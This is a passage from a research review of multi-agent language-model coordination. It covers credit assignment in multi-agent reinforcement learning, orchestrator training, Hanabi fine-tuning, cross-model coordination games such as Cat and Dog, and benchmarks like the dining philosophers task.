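Turn-taking causes a problem for GRPO that doesn't arise in a single round of replies. *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains that attempts at the same task diverge as the agents respond to one another. If the planner writes a good plan in one attempt and a poor one in another, the solver gets two different prompts. Comparing the rewards from those attempts then penalizes the solver for the planner's poor plan.

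*Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups attempts separately for each agent and turn. On planning puzzles such as pathfinding and Sudoku, accuracy rose from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. Average gains were smaller in coding (3.9–7.6%) and maths (9.0–17.9%).

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a more precise way to divide the reward, using Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the team's reward across every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the main agent alone would earn 0.4, the helper alone nothing and the two together 1.0. The helper adds 0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.3, and the main agent gets the remaining 0.7. The drawback is that the method requires estimates of what incomplete teams would have earned.

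Averages over sampled attempts vary so much that training needs many attempts. A critic can reduce this noise without the extra attempts. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* develops one version with a central critic and another with a critic for each agent.

### Training an orchestrator

MAGRPO improves the replies of a fixed pair of agents. *History Matters* (2026) points out that such methods assume someone has already chosen the agents and decided how to combine their work. An orchestrator can learn to make those decisions.

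Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that creates subagents and gives them tasks to do in parallel. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents are frozen and their outputs are left out of the training objective, so only the orchestrator learns. This avoids much of the credit problem, because training treats the subagents as part of the environment and assigns credit only to the orchestrator's decisions. However, the subagents don't learn to work with the orchestrator or with one another.

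To discourage pointless delegation, Kimi measures the "critical steps" of a run. For each stage, this is the number of steps the orchestrator takes plus the number taken by the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and its three subagents take 10, 4 and 4, the stage has 12 critical steps, although the team takes 20 steps in total. Splitting the 10-step job into two parallel jobs of 5 steps would reduce the critical steps to 7, while splitting a 4-step job would leave them at 12. During training, accuracy and the average number of parallel agents rose together. According to the technical report, waiting time fell by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent.

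Running more agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. An orchestrator also has to avoid duplicated work and needless waiting.

The orchestrator can be smaller than the models it directs. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to assign work to models with 20 and 30 billion, making up to four calls at a time. The model first learned to imitate 4,470 successful runs by a larger model, then trained on 3,742 maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. This set excluded problems that the larger model had solved in all or none of eight attempts, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the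 same problem.

### Learning Hanabi from recorded games

Ramesh and colleagues avoided the late team reward by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on recorded Hanabi games played by stronger language models.

The first method trained the model to copy moves and explanations by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised its score by about 21%. The paper's example suggests that the model had misunderstood the game. Before training, it reasoned that no card could be played onto an empty stack and that its partner could see their own hand, so any clue would be redundant. After training, it pointed out the partner's 1s, and the partner played one. The gain came mainly in games with two or three players. With four or five, the model sometimes became overconfident and lost its lives early.

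The second method used GRPO, with o3's ratings of the legal moves as rewards. For each recorded position, the small model produced 16 replies, and each reply was scored by the rating of the move it chose. If four replies chose moves rated 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.5, training would make the first reply more likely and the last less likely. This did not require playing the rest of the game. Training used about 6,000 examples from 160 games.

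| Scaffold | Before | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock: the program lists what past clues imply | 4.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 (156%) |
| Mycroft: the model keeps track itself | 1.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 (388%) |

With Sherlock, the trained model scored 4.2 points more than GPT-4.1, the best non-reasoning model in the study. It remained about 3 points behind o4-mini with both scaffolds. The small model's scores come from 20 games per scaffold, on deals it had not trained on. The larger models mostly played a different set of deals, so the remaining gap is approximate.

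A rating for every move makes credit assignment much easier, but the small model then depends on the accuracy of o3's ratings. If o3 overrates a clue that human partners would misread, the small model learns to give that clue. The small model also never plays with a partner during training, so it can't learn that a clue has failed and try another. Ramesh and colleagues leave live self-play to future work and propose starting it from their trained model.

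### Learning links and efforts with ToMPO

In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained a small model on decisions by o3. In their games, players choose whom to link with and then how much effort to invest. In one version, the group's total effort is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If a player in a group of three invests 1, each player receives 0.5, so the investor loses 0.5 even though the group gains 0.5 overall. Each player has its own payoff, so the task isn't fully cooperative.

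Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was first trained to copy o3's effort decisions. It then learned to choose its links through reinforcement learning, with data from 126 simulations in which o3 played every role. Training inserted each of the small model's link choices into the network that o3's players had formed, and compared the result with o3's own network and with the best networks available. The small model therefore learned to fit in with the other players' recorded choices, but those players couldn't react to it.

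Zhang and colleagues report a 35% improvement over GRPO in compliance and cooperative outcomes. Compliance means following the rules of the game, which a model breaks if, for example, it lists five numbers when there are six players. A more compliant model doesn't always achieve a better cooperative outcome. In the shared-investment game, GPT-4o scored a perfect 1 for compliance but only 0.45 for cooperative outcome, while the untrained Qwen model scored 0.78 and 0.71. Because the 35% figure covers both measures, much of the improvement could come from fewer formatting mistakes.

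### What transferred to other tasks

The best evidence of transfer comes from the Hanabi model. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on a game in which ten copies each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The players don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. After training, the share of games won rose from 61.0% to 73.0% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another. If the games are independent, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

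The other changes were smaller:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EventQA, questions about events in a text of 64,000 tokens | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| IFBench, following instructions, average | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths, average | 48.7 | 50.0 |

The improvement on EventQA grew with the length of the text, which fits the idea that the model had become better at tracking events. The change on IFBench was within the reported spread.

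The guessing game doesn't necessarily reward reasoning about other players. If the total is 20 too low and all ten copies add 5, the new total is 30 too high. A group whose members remember their past guesses and take smaller steps will avoid such swings, even if no member thinks about the others. Training on Hanabi might have taught the model to make better use of past feedback, which could explain the extra wins.

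Competitive self-play has also led to gains outside the original game. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes SPIRAL, in which a language model plays zero-sum games against itself and gets better at maths and general reasoning. Since one player's gain is the other's loss in these games, the improvement can't come from having learned to cooperate. A better score on other tasks after cooperative training may likewise reflect more careful reasoning rather than better cooperation.

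### Separating cooperation from other skills

As a control, researchers could train the same 4-billion-parameter model on single-player puzzles with equally long prompts, the same output format and move ratings of similar quality. If the model then improved just as much at the guessing game, the gain would not depend on practice with a cooperative game.

The two Hanabi scaffolds provide a partial control. Sherlock tracks what the clues imply, so better record-keeping can't easily explain the 7.5-point gain with that scaffold. But the model still had to learn which moves score points and how to work out probabilities. A stricter test would select positions where the model knows the rules and describes the state correctly, then check whether it chooses better clues than before fine-tuning.

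Changing the partner while keeping the cards the same would reveal more. A clue that helps a partner who plays newly indicated cards immediately may lose a life with one who treats the same clue as a warning not to discard. If the model changed its clues to suit a partner after observing several of that partner's turns, knowing the rules and keeping an accurate record of the cards would not be enough to explain the change. The same test could be applied to MAGRPO's coding pairs, whose main comparisons keep each helper with the partner it trained with. A main agent that has learned to cooperate should write a different function for a reliable helper than for one that often makes mistakes, provided it can see examples of the helper's work.

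## Coordinating with a partner built by someone else

MAGRPO's coding pairs trained together, and most of the language-model teams in Hanabi and ALEM were copies of one model. Agents from different developers have neither advantage when they first meet. Hayler and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied such meetings in nine games, most of them small enough to work out a good choice by hand. A low score in these games is therefore better evidence of poor coordination than a low score in full Hanabi.

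### Cat and Dog

In the game they analyse most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is on the other side of a wall and has to name the animal. Alice and Bob share every reward, and Alice moves first.

| Alice's move | What follows |
|---|---|
| End the game | The pair gets 1 |
| Remove the wall | The pair pays 5, but Bob sees the animal and earns 10 by naming it, for a total of 5 |
| Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | Signalling is free. Bob can guess, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline and take 0.5 |

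The light tells Bob everything he needs if both players use the same code. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and the players can't discuss which to use. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than the safe 5 only if p is above 0.75. For strangers with no reason to prefer either code, p is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing on average, so even ending the game at once would be better. Alice should remove the wall, just as strangers in the original lever game should pull the lever that gives 0.9. If she signals instead, guessing is better for Bob than the certain 0.5 from declining only if p is above 0.525, so he should decline if he has no idea which code she is using.

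### What text agents did

The models were told in their prompts that their partner would be an independently developed agent and that they should aim for the best possible score with such partners. Text agents, which choose one move at a time, still tended to signal, and their scores with other models were well below 5.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini played Alice and recognised that nothing favoured either code. It then argued that "on" usually goes with the first option, which was the cat, and turned on the light. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought a light was most naturally read as a warning, so it guessed dog and the pair lost 10 points. It never considered taking the 0.5 points instead. Each model had a reason to think its own code was natural, but couldn't use that reason to predict what the other would do.

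Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times to see what it tended to do. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. This is probably because a text agent decides only about the animal in front of it and doesn't have to plan for the other. An Alice who sees a cat can reasonably conclude that the light will suggest a cat, and an Alice who sees a dog can reasonably conclude that it will suggest a dog. Even a copy of the same model was not a dependable partner. Over 100 games with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5.

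Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly. They removed the wall as Alice, and as Bob they declined to guess when the light was their only information.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. The information would help a model that always read the light the same way, because it could signal and expect to earn 10. These models had no consistent code, but the information made them more confident that they shared one. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo saw a dog, they went from removing the wall in over 95% of cases to about half.

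Changing the wording without changing the payoffs also affected how the models played. When the light was red or blue instead of on or off, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game immediately.

The same kind of mistake appeared in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Gemini 3 Pro gave the clue "1" to get its partner to play a red 1. The clue also pointed to a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. GPT-5.2 followed a convention among experienced players that clues point only to useful cards, and played the older of the two. That card was the yellow 1, so the game ended with a score of 0.

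### More reasoning and newer models

Cat and Dog requires a few lines of arithmetic and some doubt about the partner, and GPT-5 mini played it worse when it reasoned for longer. Its average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning made it more likely to conclude without good reason that a shared convention existed. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.75 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

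Three newer models moved in the other direction. The table shows how often they removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones from the same developer. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Google's models improved. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is only possible by removing the wall. The study did not include the leading models of December 2026, and since the newer model did better in one case and worse in the other, there is little basis for guessing how they would play.

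### Programs that fit only their own partner

A code agent writes one program for Alice and another for Bob before play begins. It has to decide what the light means for both animals, so it doesn't make the mistake of turning the light on every time. The five models in this test were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each wrote six pairs of programs per game, and Hayler and colleagues then swapped the partners.

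The table includes two further games. The first is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog that replaces the animals and the light with levers and shapes, and revealing the answer every time earns 50 points. In the second, Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one. Each turn subtracts a point, and a good pair finishes with about −5.

| Game | With the partner written alongside it | With another program from the same model | With a program from another model |
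|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten-round version | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In Cat and Dog, pairing programs from different models worked about as well as having Bob toss a coin. Some models' separately written programs did work well together. Gemini's scored a perfect 10 when paired with each other, while Claude's scored −7.5 because they tended to use opposite codes. Each score comes from only three pairings, so the gap may not reflect a lasting difference between the models.

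Researchers usually test trained agents by pairing separate runs of one implementation. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this test is too easy by also varying the implementation details. For other-play, the training method introduced with the lever game, results on the usual test predicted results on the harder one reasonably well. The table suggests that this doesn't hold for language models. In the ten-round game, programs did much better with a partner written by the same model than with one written by a different model.

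In Narrow Tunnel, two sensible rules can clash. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the agent moving right should give way, while GPT-5.2 wrote that it should go first. If Claude's program moves right and GPT's moves left, both wait. If they swap directions, both try to enter and neither can. Hayler and colleagues compare this with a video of two Waymo cars, each hesitating to let the other through a narrow passage.

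### Why alphabetical order is fragile

Code agents often tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by sorting the light's states and the animals, then matching the first state with the first animal. Since "cat" comes before "dog", the first state would mean cat. But agents disagreed about which state came first. Some put "on" before "off", while others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, and arrived at the opposite code. Alphabetical order also puts "off" first. The order of the animals can change too, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in a German description.

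In the ten-round game, three models chose three incompatible codes for the same two shapes and two levers. Grok followed the order in which the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted them alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek used a square for "same lever as before" and a circle for "the other one". Grok and Gemini each expected other models to choose the same rule they had. A program could have recovered after the first round by comparing its partner's signal with the right answer, but Grok's program ignored the history because Grok assumed the convention would hold.

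### When words help

Sorting worked very well in one game, Tiny Hanabi. Each of two players gets a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before replying. If both choose B, they earn a safe 8. They can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card it holds.

Hayler and colleagues used two versions of the game. In their adjusted version, "A for 1 and C for 2" pays the same as the reverse, so a method that uses only the payoffs can't choose between the codes and would take the safe choice, which pays 8. Almost all the programs matched A with 1, and programs from different models averaged 9.5 together. In the original version, only the reverse code can always earn 10. Some programs used it and others kept to the alphabetical one, so the average across models was 6.5, less than the safe choice pays. The programs coordinated better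 when both codes paid the same than when one paid more, because the better code was not the familiar one.

Words helped text agents in Hint-Guess. Both players can see both hands of cards, and each card has a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and must point to it by showing one of its own. If the hinter has an identical card, the choice is easy. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the hinter holds 1A and 3C, and the target is 2B. Showing 3C works even though it resembles neither of the guesser's cards, because a hinter who meant 1A would have shown its own 1A.

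Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the hint a person would give in every game of the three easier types. In the hardest type, which combines resemblance with this sort of elimination, they did so 94% of the time, and the pairs won 92% of games. Failures tended to come from overthinking. In one, the hinter showed 1B to mean 1B, but GPT-5.4 had devised a scheme in which 1B meant something else. Code agents routinely used such schemes. They sorted both hands and matched cards by position, so they did poorly with one another in a game that text agents found easy.

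Descriptions can also help models find a plan that trial and error tends to miss. In another game, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Alice can see which it is and can jump before Bob decides whether to pull the lever. Her jump makes sense only if there is a trampoline, so Bob can infer that he should pull. Agents that learn by practice usually settle on never jumping and never pulling, since neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Several language models worked out the better plan from the rules.

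### The lever with a red arrow

In a variant of the lever game, one lever pays the most, at 1.01, and another has a big red arrow on it. Partners could reasonably coordinate on either, but they get nothing if they choose different levers. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Other models switched between the two.

Unlike in Cat and Dog, where the players had no good reason to prefer either code, the players here have a good reason to choose one lever and a good reason to choose another, with no rule about which reason should take priority. A clearer label on the arrow wouldn't solve this problem, because everyone already understands the arrow.

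### Coordination-friendly definitions

Developers could agree beforehand on a general method for language models too. Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add a short shared text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to their agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It suggests checking whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one in use, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

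"On means cat" fails the check, so Alice removes the wall. A group of text agents that included Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in every pairing with the definition, but averaged about 3.3 across their 16 pairings without it. Examples of good play from three other games raised that average only to about 4.3, and with five games per pairing, the improvement could be due to chance. Code agents from different models went from −0.51 to 4.46.

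Cat and Dog is a favourable case because one careful player is enough. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and name it without a definition. Results for text agents playing with copies of themselves were less consistent in other games. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge. If both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, it collapses, and the penalty is 1,000 points.

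| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ten-round version | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi, original | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

The ten-round game shows how excess caution can lower scores. Alice could signal in the first round while Bob takes the safe 0.5. Once they learn the right answer, they know what the signal meant and can earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Although the code is no longer a guess by then, it still fails the definition's check because another code would have worked equally well, so the agents give up points to reveal the answer in all ten rounds. The definition eliminated the few serious failures, which had affected 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's, but it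 lowered their scores by about 46 and 33 points per game, respectively.

Judging by Grok's score in Brittle Bridge without the definition, the bridge collapsed in about one game in seven. The definition seems to have prevented the collapses, but total failures rose from 14% to 30% of games because each agent now waited for the other to go first. One of them has to go first, and any rule for choosing which one is arbitrary. The code agents had succeeded in the adjusted Tiny Hanabi, but adding the definition lowered their scores between models from 9.5 to 7.1.

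### Letting a model write the definition

Hayler and colleagues then searched for a better text automatically, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge:

1. Grok 4.1 Fast writes a batch of programs for each game without seeing any definition.
2. A language model acting as a critic revises the programs that break the definition under test.
3. The revised programs play with one another, and their average score becomes the definition's score.
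4. GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewords a point in one of the best definitions, and the new version goes through the same test.

A definition is discarded only if another does at least as well in both games and better in one. After 20 rounds of changes, the selected definition was a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written text. It calls for actions that would make sense under any of several plausible ways the partner might understand the situation. This is closer to the reasoning behind p in Cat and Dog than a ban on conventions is, because it allows a signal that most partners would understand.

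Although the search had used only programs, the learned definition raised Grok's overall score as a text agent more than the hand-written one did. It brought modest gains when programs from different models played together, but none when separate programs from the same model did. In the small version of Hanabi, neither definition helped text agents. Players there can't take a penalty to look at the cards directly instead of relying on conventions, so they need to judge which conventions a partner is likely to know.

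### Two halves of a maze

Players who can talk can propose a convention instead of guessing one. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether language models take advantage of this. Two agents each got a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on each move. The score is the share of the distance to the goal that they covered, and it can be negative if they end up further away.

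The researchers also gave both half-maps to a single agent, to separate skill at mazes from skill at working together. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The drop was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones. The single agent had some advantage, because it could review its whole route before submitting, while a pair's moves counted as soon as both agreed. The researchers also prompted every agent to hurry, which may have discouraged careful introductions.

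GPT-5 was close to an exception. Its performance dropped very little when it worked with a copy of itself, even in 10 × 10 mazes, and its few failures in the standard mazes came from the software that read its answers.

In one failure between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) look the same either way, so nothing revealed the mismatch at first. One sentence stating the order of the coordinates would have prevented the misunderstanding.

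Stronger models tended to begin by defining the coordinates. OpenAI's o3 did this, gave the starting position and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's style and stopped trying to establish the complete map.

Davidson and colleagues tested this further by letting o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. At that point, o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't give away the route. The pair's score still rose substantially. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had already been talking.

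Mixed pairs generally scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself, but they could score lower than the weaker model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, each did better with a copy than with each other. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been an exception to the upper limit, since it scored higher with two other models than any of the three did with copies. Those scores are too uncertain to be sure, and Claude's score with itself was artificially low because the software misread games in which the two copies explored separately.

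### Mixed teams in Hanabi and ALEM

Results from longer games seem to conflict on how well mixed teams do. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, with each model keeping its own record of the game. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns. This is encouraging, given how badly self-play agents often do with unfamiliar partners, but it comes from one pair of models, and the researchers call it preliminary.

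Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on the hardest setting in ALEM and compared each with the average score its three models had earned in uniform teams. Coordination was lower in all six, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while the score for tasks that one agent can do alone was 1.1 points higher. The table gives the coordination scores, calculated from their results. It also gives the lowest score that any of the three models earned in a uniform team, which is closer to the comparison in Hanabi.

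| Warrior, forager, miner | Mixed team | Average of uniform teams | Lowest uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 7.4 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 5.0 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
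| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.6 | 11.9 | 8.8 |

Three of the six teams, like the Hanabi teams, scored higher than their weakest member but lower than their strongest, so part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline.

The tasks also differ in how much a strong member can help the team. Hanabi players act one at a time and every correct card adds a point, so a better player can make better use of its own turns even if its teammates play as before. Partial scoring also means that a misread clue does less harm. On ALEM's hardest setting, most joint tasks need all three agents, often in the same step, so one agent in the wrong place can waste the others' work.

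Suppose a good model does its part of a joint action 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. Three good models succeed together 73% of the time (0.9³), three weak ones 22% (0.6³), and one good model with two weak ones 32% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6). The mixed team does better than the weak team, but worse than the 39% that its three members average in uniform teams (73%, 22% and 22%). A mixed team can therefore fall short of ALEM's baseline even if its members understand one another perfectly.

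This arithmetic can't explain why a mixed team would do worse than a uniform team of its weakest model. The clearest example is a team of Gemini and two Gemma models. It scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior, although both Gemma models scored around 9 in uniform teams. Tessera and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how they communicate, how far ahead they plan or how they time their actions. Rotating the roles raised the score to 8.6, so the roles probably affected the result too. Most mixed teams played only ten episodes, and the researchers regard the results as initial evidence.

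Teams of different models do best when their members don't have to match their actions. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents work on the same long task and pool their notes in a shared store. Every model did better in a mixed team than alone, and the weaker ones gained most. A useful note can help a model that would have written it differently. But sharing can also spread mistakes. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), small models debated in teams, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than the best team made up of only one of those models. On one set of maths problems, a team of Qwen and Llama models got 33.7% right, while Qwen models alone got 58.8%.

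*Consilience* (2026) reports an effect similar to that of roles in ALEM, in groups where each member holds a private piece of the evidence. Mixed groups could match strong uniform ones, but their results depended more on which model received which piece. A developer who chooses the whole team can try several assignments, but someone whose agent is paired with a stranger's usually can't, and may not know which model is stronger.

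## Exchanging information and agreeing on who does what

Copies of one model avoid some of the misunderstandings that arise between strangers, but they can fail because they reason alike, as when two people meet in a doorway and keep stepping to the same side. Talking ought to help, as it did in ALEM, although Khatua and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested often sent poor messages. Agents that can talk still have to avoid all making the same choice, combine what they each know, and respond to teammates' requests.

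### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formalised in 1965, is the standard example of programs that block one another. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, no forks remain. The philosophers are then in a deadlock, where each waits for a neighbour to finish and nobody ever eats.

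*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses copies of the same language model as the philosophers in the dining philosophers problem. Each philosopher sees only the forks next to it. At each step, it can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down any forks it holds, or wait. A philosopher holding two forks eats and then returns them. A game lasts up to 30 steps.

Five agents who all reach left deadlock every time. If each tosses a coin to choose a side, all five forks leave the table only when everyone chooses left or everyone chooses right. In any other case, two neighbours reach for the same fork and at least one other fork stays free. The chance of a deadlock on the first step is therefore

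2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 = 6.25%

Choosing a side at random works better here than careful reasoning if the reasoning leads every copy to the same side. The table shows what the models did without messages. The last row shows a program that picks any legal action at random throughout the game, including waiting and putting forks down, so its rate differs from 6.25%.

| Model | Deadlocks, all act at once | Meals per step, all act at once | Deadlocks, acting in turn |
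|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

Each deadlock rate comes from 20 or 30 games, so the uncertainty is large. GPT-5.2's true rate could be from 11% to 47%, so it may deadlock no more often than random actions do. The deadlock rate is also an imperfect measure of how well a group works together. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate about equally often, and more often than the random program, although Grok deadlocked almost three times as often as GPT-5.2. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could still put one down.

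Taking turns removes most of the difficulty, because each philosopher sees which forks the others have already taken. Claude was the main exception. In its deadlocked games, which mostly ran out of time, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini. Claude's philosophers still ate slightly more meals per step than Gemini's, which never deadlocked but ate fewer than two meals in 30 steps.

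### Messages and imposed rules

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, with all philosophers acting at once.

| Condition | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps, no messages | 85% | 0.15 |
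| Prompt: predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt: sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt: fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers, no messages | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no clear difference, and Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate was higher with it (93%) than without it (77%). In a single round, all the agents announce their plans before hearing anyone else's. If all five announce "left" and then switch to the right, they deadlock on that side instead. Further rounds let one philosopher offer to wait and the others plan around that offer. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time, which was enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 games, but three rounds require four to five times as many calls to the model.

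The fixed order adds no overhead. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered philosophers take the left fork first, and nobody takes a second fork before having the first. A deadlock requires all five to hold their left forks or all five to hold their right forks, which can't happen here because even and odd philosophers start on different sides. With five philosophers, this rule produced more meals than any other condition, although the meals were shared less evenly than with three rounds of messages.

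The order is itself a convention, so philosophers from different developers would have to agree on it beforehand.

Agents did well when prompted to predict what their neighbours would do, but the prompt also advised them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach at once. That advice is already most of a solution, so the result doesn't show that reasoning about others is enough.

The improvement with ten philosophers is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a complete deadlock is a smaller fraction of the possible arrangements at a bigger table, but this would help much less if agents had a strong habit of reaching for one side. If agents chose sides by coin toss, the chance of deadlock on the first step would fall from 6.25% with five philosophers to 0.2% with ten. If a habit alone caused a 90% deadlock rate with five, it would still cause about 81% with ten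 (0.9²). Gemini's agents therefore probably behaved differently at the bigger table, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, the rules for acting and exchanging messages, determines whether a model coordinates. Their results show how much the protocol matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model. The model matters too, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under the same rules.

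### Facts spread over many agents

Agents need very little information to avoid a collision, but other tasks require them to pool a lot of it. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 computing problems, each with its data split equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files, and every agent then had to submit the full answer.

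Ten of the problems, such as finding the largest number, only require combining partial results. Another ten, such as computing a running total along a row, depend mainly on neighbouring agents' data. The last ten, which include sorting, can require data from every agent. The average success rate over all sizes and problems was 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

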